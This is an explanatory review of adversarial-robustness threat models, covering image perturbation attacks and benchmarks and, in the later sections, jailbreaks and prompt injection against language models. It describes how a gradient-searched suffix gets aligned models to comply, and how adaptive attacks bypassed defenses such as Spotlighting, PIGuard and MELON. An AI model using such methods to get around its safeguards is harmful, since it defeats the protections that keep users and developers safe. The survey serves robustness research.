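# Threat models for adversarial robustness: fixed, adaptive and correlated attacks

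## What does a robustness test assume about the attacker?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model works when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often they succeed. The count depends as much on the attacker they assume as on the model. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, a claim that a defense works is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

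The best-known attack on an image classifier comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The picture became a standard illustration, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

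Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a cost J(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the network's answer for input x is far from the correct label y. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the cost:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether slightly increasing each number in the image would raise or lower the loss. The attacker ignores the gradient's size and moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. For GoogLeNet, ε was 0.007, about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary image files. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect to many small changes adding up. In a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results, these changes shift the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average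 size of a weight. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01 (invented figures), the output shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5, although each input moves by only 0.007.

For language models, the corresponding case is a request that a chatbot's developer has trained it to refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the wording of such requests intact and appended a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A computer search picked the string to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a reply that opens with agreement tends to go on to the forbidden content. In each round, the search used gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens, measured the exact effect of a random sample of them, and kept the one that made the agreeing opening most probable. Zou and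 colleagues ran the search over many requests and several models at once to find one string that would work on all of them. An attack in which one perturbation or prompt works on many inputs or requests is called a universal attack.

Both cases fit the definition in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which counts any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. In a lecture summary, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, explains that the input need not be a slightly altered copy of something else. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose because it would confuse the model. He also says the attack need not succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *Adversarial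 Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applying it only to a modified input that does cause an error.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the right answer for an image depends on the image. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so researchers limit how much the attacker may change the original image. Instructions for a weapon are forbidden whatever prompt a language model receives, so there is no natural limit on the prompt. Success is also harder to establish than with a wrong image label, because a person, or quite often another language model, has to judge whether a reply is harmful.

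### Goals and access

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a language model to give help it is supposed to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker violates. A jailbreaker works against the model's designer and usually wants harmful content, while an injector works against the user and may want private data, deleted files or an email sent in the user's name. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and call this kind "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful for stating threat models because it separates attacks on the designer from attacks on the user.

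Attackers also differ in whether they need a specific error (targeted) or accept any error (untargeted). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains that the gradient method above works for both. The untargeted attacker uses it to raise the loss on the correct label, and the targeted attacker uses it to lower the loss on the label they want. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder trying to enter a guarded building needs its face-recognition system to mistake them for someone with access, because being mistaken for a random stranger wouldn't get them in.

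White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and therefore its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box access. In one, the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for each possible output, and in the other, only the final text or label. The number of queries also matters. Some authors use "black-box" for an attacker who cannot query the model at all.

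Robustness researchers mostly prefer to assume a knowledgeable attacker. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues still let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each query qualify, but a single random vector that it adds to every output does not, because the attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

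### What "i.i.d." leaves out

The usual guarantees of machine learning depend on the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same source as its training examples, with the same mix of easy and hard, common and rare cases. "Independent" means that no input depends on the others. When both conditions hold, the error rate on a test set is a fair estimate of the error rate in use.

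The assumption that each input comes from the ordinary distribution and the assumption that inputs are chosen independently can fail separately. Suppose a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image and errs on 2% of ordinary photographs. If it receives 1,000 separately chosen photographs, it will make about 20 errors, and rarely many more or fewer. If someone instead picks one photograph at random and sends it 1,000 times, each query taken alone still comes from the ordinary distribution, and the average over many such runs is still 20 errors. But 98% of the runs contain no errors and 2% contain 1,000. An attacker who can see the outcomes before deciding what to resend can produce 1,000 errors deliberately by repeating a photograph that the classifier got wrong.

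Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, observes that most research on adversarial examples breaks only the "identical" half of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. The researcher alters an ordinary input, records whether the model errs, and repeats the process with a new, unrelated input.

### The standard metric

The usual measure of robustness assumes that procedure. In its definition, f is the model, p is the distribution of ordinary inputs x with correct labels y, and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The indicator **1**(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

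$$\text{robust error} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\Big]$$

For one starting point x, the maximum measures the worst case, so a single permitted change that leads to a wrong answer is enough to count as an error, even among billions that don't. The expectation 𝔼 then averages the result over starting points drawn at random from the ordinary distribution, so the attacker does not choose them. If 300 out of 1,000 test photographs have at least one harmful change within S, the robust error is 30%, even though an attacker free to choose the photograph would succeed every time. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, therefore call the metric "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee".

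For images, S is most often the set of changes that alter each pixel value by at most ε, commonly 8/255. This limit is meant to keep the correct label the same, so that nobody has to relabel the altered image. Researchers disagree about how well such small changes represent real attacks.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the same expression into a recipe for training:

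$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here L is a smooth loss that stands in for the number of errors. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand it. Training a model on attacks against itself is called adversarial training.

A maximum is harder to estimate from a sample than an average. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Evaluators therefore search for the worst change instead of sampling. A common method is projected gradient descent, which repeats the small gradient step many times and pulls the image back into S whenever it leaves. If the search finds a harmful change, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, a better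 search might still have found one. The error a test reports is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error, and a weak search can make a defense look more robust than it is.

Tests of language models often have a similar structure. They search over prompts for each request and average the results over a list of requests, though S may now include nearly any text. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. To interpret this rate, readers need to know what counts as one attack and how many attempts it includes. For example, the share of single prompts that work is a different quantity from the share of requests for which a prompt works within a hundred attempts.

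### Three questions about any test

*Did the attacker adapt the attack to this defense?* A static attack is one the tester fixed without regard to the defense, such as a published list of old jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defense. Full access to a model doesn't make an attack adaptive, since a tester who has every parameter can still just replay an old list. Carlini and colleagues consider it hardly better to run a well-known attack program with its default settings, because its developers tuned those settings on earlier defenses.

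*Do the inputs depend on one another?* If they do, the attack is correlated. In the simplest version, the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model errs, then repeats the one it got wrong. An attacker can do this without knowing about the defense, so a correlated attack may or may not be adaptive.

*Does the model stay the same between attempts?* Developers normally train a model and freeze its parameters before deploying it. Goodfellow explains that engineers can check a frozen model before release, but cannot yet verify in advance that a model will learn well if it keeps training after release. A stateful defense, by contrast, uses earlier queries to decide how to handle the current one, perhaps by rejecting near-copies. A dynamic model changes its decision rule during deployment, for instance through further training. (Goodfellow calls both "dynamic".) A randomized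 defense draws fresh random numbers for each query, so it can give different outputs for the same input, but the probability of each output stays the same as long as the numbers always come from the same distribution.

The word "fixed" has different meanings in the answers to two of these questions. A fixed attack is a static one, and a fixed model is one whose rule does not change, including a randomized defense with a constant distribution. Someone who downloads a model and spends a month designing an attack for it is running an adaptive attack on a fixed model. Replaying last year's jailbreaks every month against a commercial chatbot is a fixed attack on a changing model. If the success rate falls, that may show only that the company has dealt with the prompts on the list. The tester may not even know that the model has changed, because companies often update hosted models without announcing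 it, as Rando and colleagues note.

### Who moves first

Suppose a defender can install filter A, which stops attack 1 and misses attack 2, or filter B, which stops attack 2 and misses attack 1. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender installs the matching filter and no attack gets through. If the defender has to commit first and the attacker can see the choice, every attack gets through. The filters and attacks are the same in both games. In general, with E(d, a) for the error when defense d meets attack a,

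$$\max_a \min_d E(d,a) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a E(d,a)$$

On the left, the attacker commits first and the defender responds; on the right, the order is reversed. Each side does at least as well moving second as moving first, and often much better. The training formula of Mądry and colleagues has the minimum on the outside, so the attacker moves second.

Gilmer and colleagues explain what the defender gains from seeing the attack first. If a procedure for producing attacks ignores the defender's model, its attacks are just another distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. But if the procedure depends on the model's parameters, there is no stable distribution to learn, since every new version of the model brings new attacks. Goodfellow judges that the defender usually wins when the attacker goes first, and he calls the defender going first the main reason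 the problem remains unsolved. He adds that a paper which assumes white-box access also assumes that the defender goes first, even if it doesn't mention this, because the attacker cannot have full knowledge of a model that does not yet exist.

In practice, attackers and defenders often take turns. Spammers change their messages, filter operators retrain on the new messages, and the spammers adapt again. A defender in that position can be reactive, responding to attacks after seeing them, if the response is quick and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. Someone who releases a model's parameters for download cannot recall the copies, so they need a proactive defense that withstands attacks nobody has invented yet.

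## Does the standard benchmark describe a real attacker?

Under the standard metric, the attacker receives a random photograph and may alter it slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack a real product under those constraints. They sorted attacks into five levels by how freely an attacker can choose the input, then looked for a product under threat at each level.

| Level of freedom | Starting point | What the attacker may submit | Real case |
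|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A copy that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | Any version that still shows the same thing | Pirated pay-per-view boxing |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | Anything that looks ordinary to a person | Banned visitors disguising themselves to pass cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | Anything that carries the payload | Spam and malware |
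| Unconstrained input | Free choice | Anything | A stolen phone with face unlock |

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the original. The pirate has to show that match, but viewers want to see it and will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Spammers and malware authors have no original to stay close to. They write the message or program from scratch. The message only has to deliver the advertisement and the program only has to run. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has no human audience.

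The middle row is less well supported. Besides the disguised visitors, Gilmer and colleagues considered a television advertisement with a hidden command to a voice assistant. They concede that the command needs to sound innocent only if someone is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

They found no compelling example for the top row. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, because they can deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one or start from a different image.

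Yet well over fifty defense papers shared a rule set closest to that top row. The attacker gets a random starting point and may change it by at most ε, with the size of the change measured by an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed.

ℓp distances work badly even as measures of what people notice. Few people will see the difference if a picture shifts by one pixel, but where black meets white, the shift changes pixel values by 255 levels, about 32 times the common ℓ∞ limit of 8. Raising the limit doesn't help, since one image can look almost identical to the original while another at the same ℓ2 distance looks plainly damaged.

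### The stop sign

The most common motivating example in these papers is an attacker who makes a tiny change to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues compared this example with the benchmark's rules, which give the attacker a random input and allow only a tiny change. This attacker could pick the intersection, or look for the sign that cars already read worst. The change also doesn't have to be tiny. A well-known demonstration on physical signs used alterations that anyone could see.

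They then asked whether someone who wanted to cause a crash would choose this method. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. Cars have to cope with missing or misleading signs anyway, because wind blows signs over, some intersections lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A detector that resists faint patterns but misses more ordinary signs isn't obviously an improvement. Carlini and colleagues add that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

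The advantage of a subtle alteration over a bag is that nobody will remove it. But an attacker can get the same advantage from any change that passers-by won't report, such as scratches or old stickers.

Other common examples don't describe a realistic attacker either. A driver could print a license plate that a traffic camera misreads, but the photograph would then just go to a human reviewer. With a clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, the reviewer couldn't read it either. A forger could alter a check so that a machine reads a larger amount, but the bank can reverse the payment as soon as a teller looks at the image.

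### In defense of a toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues accept the study of small perturbations but object to presenting it as security work. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped establish the metric, and they report that he and his 2014 coauthors intended it as a toy problem with easy evaluation and hoped that solutions would generalize.

The evaluation is easy because small changes don't affect the correct label, so a tester can score any number of altered copies automatically. Larger changes may affect the label, so a person has to check it.

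Researchers also have reasons to study the problem that don't involve an attacker. In a footnote to the critique, Goodfellow defends small-perturbation work as basic research on deep networks that may matter for security later. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argue that a worst-case search can reveal failures that random testing would miss. They also use robustness to compare machines with people. Some classifiers beat people on ordinary images, yet small changes can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. Small changes can also fool people, at least when they see an image only briefly. The maintainers of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, list further uses, including interpretability and transfer learning, where a model trained for one task is adapted for another.

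These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't make a high score evidence of security. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting such defenses as contributions to machine learning rather than to security.

The reply that does bear on security comes from Carlini and colleagues. They accept that ℓp robustness doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but hold that a model without it will almost certainly fail realistic attacks as well. The logic is simple. Let S be the small changes and S′ a larger set that contains them. An attacker with more options can do everything that one with fewer can, so

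$$S \subseteq S' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust error}(S) \le \text{robust error}(S')$$

This holds only if the realistic attacker has all the options in S. The pirate does, since someone who can crop a video can also slightly change its pixels. A malware author may not, because the altered program still has to run. The two attackers must also know the same amount about the model. The benchmark's attacker usually has the model's parameters, while a person uploading banned pictures to a social network may lose their account after one failed attempt and so have little chance to learn how the model behaves. A model could fail the standard benchmark and still stop that person most of the time.

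Under the inequality, a high error on small changes guarantees a high error on the larger set, but a model with a low error on small changes may still have a high error on the larger set. Experiments are needed to show whether progress on the toy problem helps elsewhere.

### Does robustness carry over?

Gilmer and colleagues ran an attack on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The best defense at the time, by Mądry and colleagues, had survived many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged, and changed the background as much as they liked. Every digit stayed readable, but the defense's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line across the image in a random direction and tried again if the model still answered correctly. This attack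 needed no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

That was one defense on a very simple dataset. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including ℓp changes, small spatial distortions and shifts of color. With 20 strengths per type, this made 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. Since some attacks are harder to resist than others, they scored each model relative to the best accuracy that any model reached against the same attack:

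$$\text{competitiveness ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of this model under attack } P}{\text{best accuracy of any model under attack } P}$$

In practice they estimated the denominator by training models specifically against each attack. If a defense gets 30% of images right under an attack and a model trained against that attack gets 60%, the defense scores 50.

Averaged over the 180 attacks, existing defenses had made progress, but each of the 16 models did worse than random guessing on its worst attack. A later position paper, *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), put the best defense's robustness on its worst attack at 3.3%. That figure depends heavily on which attacks are in the set and how strong the strongest are. The worst case still matters, because real attackers can also choose their attack. Robustness to one kind of change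 carries over to others to some extent, but an attacker who is free to switch can look for one where it doesn't.

### A contest without the small-change rule

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest meant to drop the limit on changes to an image while keeping labels reliable. Models would have to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle. Attackers would get the full source code and the trained model, and could submit any image. They would win if every human judge agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two and the model confidently gave the other answer. Models could abstain on any of the attackers' images, but had to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary ones. The first defense to go 90 days without a confident mistake would win half the prize pool.

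The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Its organizers expected some entrants to tailor defenses to those three, and planned to open the real contest once somebody had clearly beaten the attacks. According to the scoreboard, in September 2018 an ordinary network correctly classified 92.2% of the spatially shifted images, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of the images from the two attacks that alter pixels. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three.

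In April 2020 the organizers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last change to the project's code as September 2020, and its copy from October 2024 still carries the April 2020 notice. The perfect score was against attacks that the organizers chose before seeing the model, whereas the contest was meant to test models against attacks chosen after the attacker had seen the model.

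### The leaderboard today

The RobustBench leaderboard still ranks models under the small-change rule. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of white-box and black-box attacks, and also accepts results from attacks that researchers have adapted to a particular model. Its main table uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten classes, and limits changes to 8/255 per pixel value.

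| Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, first place | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Both rows come from RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same CIFAR-10 model in first place there. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 26% to 64% for robust models at the smaller limit of 4/255.

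The CIFAR-10 leader dates from 2024 and the CIFAR-100 leader from 2023. Further progress may have become very hard, or researchers may have moved to language models. More than a decade after the panda example, the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on 26.29% of images under a rule that was supposed to be the easy version. By the inequality above, an attacker with the same knowledge and more freedom would succeed on at least that share of images, and possibly on all of them.

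MeanSparse, a modification of the leading model on CIFAR-10, ranks second. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's. *VanillaBench* still names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* lists the best undefended CIFAR-10 models at about 99.44% on these images, so the top-ranked robust model makes about eleven times as many errors on them, and an attacker can exploit those errors without altering anything. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models average 21 percentage points below the best undefended one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a defense that lowers accuracy in this way should assume it makes the system less secure, unless they can show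 otherwise.

Goodfellow dissents from his coauthors here, in a passage of the same paper under his own name. He would weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often attackers are actually present. Suppose they send a fraction q of the inputs, obey the 8/255 rule, and always beat the undefended model. The robust CIFAR-10 leader then gives more correct answers overall when

$$73.71\,q > (99.44 - 93.68)(1-q), \quad\text{that is, } q > 7.2\%$$

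A 2018 example in the critique, which used an older defense, gave a similar threshold of 7.1%. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is wrong for most products, but it makes the disagreement concrete. To justify the robust model, a company needs some idea of how many of its users are attackers and whether they attack in this way.

### What attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence on the second point. The team, which includes security staff at Meta and Norton, concludes that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and guesswork. Apruzzese reports in slides for a talk on the paper that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems, found no real incident caused by adversarial examples in the research sense. The team also found no evidence of such attacks in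 data from a company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone.

Cost is one explanation. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, told researchers that the expensive part for criminals is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale pattern, not computing the perturbation. Since plenty of cheaper attacks already get past detectors, he saw little reason to prioritize this one.

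A real attacker may also get no feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe systems in which the user never sees the model's decision. Someone whose post fails to spread on a social network may not learn whether a classifier caught it, when, or which part of the post was responsible. Without feedback after each attempt, it is hard to search for a better input.

Researchers had paid little attention to such settings. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defenses that the team found at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% were about computer vision.

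This is stronger evidence that simple attacks are common than that subtle ones don't happen. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so it would tend to miss attacks that work by going unnoticed.

Newer papers disagree about how much the gradients matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither obtain the gradients of a network intrusion detector nor query it, and that simple changes made blindly are the more practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues instead that an attacker without gradients could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat, which is much the same search but picks candidates less efficiently. This is an assumption about attackers rather than an observation of them, but the random lines on MNIST show that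 a crude search can be enough. Such a search needs feedback and repeated attempts, so a realistic threat model should state how much feedback and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Language models

Much of the complaint about realism doesn't apply to chatbots, because people really do try to jailbreak them. These attackers can type whatever they like, which puts them at the unconstrained end of the table. A prompt injection resembles spam because it has to carry a message, in this case an instruction. If it is in an email that a person will also read, it has to look innocent too.

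Rando and colleagues argue that this realism has made the research worse in other respects. Everyone agreed on what counted as an attack on an image classifier, but the definition is less clear for language models. If any prompt that leads to harmful text counts, then so does asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed, which reveals nothing new. Attackers may also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. Retraining would be a pointless attack on an image classifier, since anyone can make their own copy inaccurate, but a language model without its refusals still has the information the attacker wants.

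The worst case is also harder to find for text than for images. Gradients are a good guide for images, which can change by tiny amounts in any direction, but text changes one token at a time. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated searches did. If so, a defender who runs only the automated search learns little about the worst case.

Testers also have to score the replies. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless or useless. If a defense filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it will score almost perfectly, because it blocks what the judge would have flagged, and harmful replies that both models miss count as safe. A chatbot that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so testers also have to measure whether the chatbot is still useful, and there is no single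 test set for this.

Rando and colleagues discuss the view, held by some researchers, that these difficulties come with finally working on the right problem. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than attacks on image classifiers, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not answer everything correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that even "never produce this" is hard to define, because a user can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions.

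They propose that researchers state whether a paper aims to demonstrate a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a vulnerability is worthwhile even if "harmful" stays vague, provided the danger is clear. Work meant to advance understanding should return to narrow, formally defined problems like those the ℓp rules once provided. They mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as one candidate. Researchers could then compare defenses on equal terms, though a real attacker could always write a longer prefix.

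## How much do results change when the attack adapts to the defense?

A weak search for adversarial inputs makes a defense look more robust than it is, and some defenses weaken the search themselves. Many published defenses for image classifiers made the gradients that attackers follow unreliable without fixing the classifiers' errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

### How a defense can hide its errors

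Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a score z for each image and answers correctly when z is above zero. A common training loss for such a model is L = log(1 + e^(−z)). Its slope shows how the loss responds to the score:

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

For an image with z = 3, the slope is about −0.05. The attacker traces this slope back to the pixels and moves each one by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In this example, that lowers the score to −1, which gives a wrong answer.

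Now the developer adds a "defense" that multiplies every score by 100. The original image scores 300 and the altered one −100, so the model classifies both as before. But the gradient at the original image is now smaller than 10⁻¹²⁸, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The attack takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the image unchanged. If this happens on every image, the tester measures a robust error no higher than the ordinary error rate. A tester who reads the code can divide the scores by 100 before computing the gradient, and the attack then causes all the same errors as it did without the defense.

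Published defenses hide the gradient in less obvious ways. Some round pixel values to a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, but the output jumps when the pixel crosses a rounding boundary. As a result, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Testers can get around this by running the real defense forward but replacing the rounding with a smooth function when they compute the gradient. They can also search for an attack by trial and error, without gradients.

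Testers of language models often replay a list of known attacks instead of searching for new ones. A filter that has learned the wording of those attacks will block them all, even if it misses the same instructions phrased differently. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of prompt injection benchmarks, whose hand-written attack strings never change.

### The record in computer vision

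Attacks designed for particular defenses have repeatedly overturned earlier results. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight defenses and warned about what they called obfuscated gradients, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives these counts and reports that later analysis has defeated over thirty peer-reviewed defenses in all. Researchers stopped considering the defeat of a single defense worth publishing.

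The 2020 result is the most worrying of these because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the thirteen defenses had already been tested against adaptive attacks. Developers who have to design the attack on their own defense may unintentionally design a weak one.

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to take that choice away from developers. It combines several attacks that need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. One of its losses is a ratio of differences between scores, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. One of its attacks uses no gradients. AutoAttack made weak tests less common, but it is still a fixed program, which is why it could overestimate the MeanSparse model's robustness on the RobustBench leaderboard.

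### Twelve language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing got worse when the field moved to language models. Developers replayed old prompts, or ran a general-purpose search with a small budget and without adapting it to the defense. They did this partly because searching over text is slow. The gradient search of Zou and colleagues makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, about 256,000 in all, to find a string of twenty tokens.

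*The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025, reports attacks on twelve defenses. All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method that generates the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of it:

- **Gradients.** This was the token search of Zou and colleagues. They used it on only one defense, because they consider such attacks still unreliable for text.
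- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking language model received the method section of the defense's own paper. It proposed an input, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per example, training adjusted the attacker's weights to favor what had worked.
- **Search.** Here the weights stayed fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts with their results and wrote eight new ones at a time. A second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10, because a bare record of failures gives no hint of which failure came close.
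- **People.** Over 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their text.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools for office and travel tasks while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. The table gives the results for five of the defenses.

| Defense | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
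|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate classifier | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

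Three other filters, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, let through 90% to 94% of the attacks when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against defenses meant to stop jailbreaks or keep a model on its assigned task, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in 98% of cases for RPO, which adds an optimized protective prompt, and in every case for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on examples of attacks. Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The attacker passed this check and still redirected the model to a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

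Attacks on the MELON defense succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from injected text, and MELON blocks it. An attacker who ran a search without knowing this mechanism succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because some inputs happened to trigger the action only in the normal run. Once the attacker knew the design and made the injected instruction conditional, so that the agent would ignore it when summarizing, the success rate rose to 95%.

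The headline figure of 1% for Spotlighting comes from a run on top of MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even the fixed attack gave little reason to trust the defense there. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defense, so it could not be used to compare the defenses. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended GPT-5 Mini, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. Spotlighting and PIGuard therefore helped, but much less than the fixed attack's 0% success rate would suggest.

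People as a group did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. This compares many people's combined results with a single run of the search, whose results vary a lot between runs. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

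The human results also depend on what the success rate counts. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of the submitted texts worked, compared with 11.1% without MELON. By that measure the defense stopped nearly all attacks, but somebody still beat it, and one success is enough for an attacker who wants to steal a single file.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank defenses. They tested each defense on the benchmark its developers had chosen, sometimes adding others, and used whichever attack they expected to work best, so a 98% on a list of harmful requests and a 71% on office tasks measure different things. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. These designs suit fewer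 tasks, but because the study left them out, it doesn't show that every kind of defense fails.

### The tests of 2026

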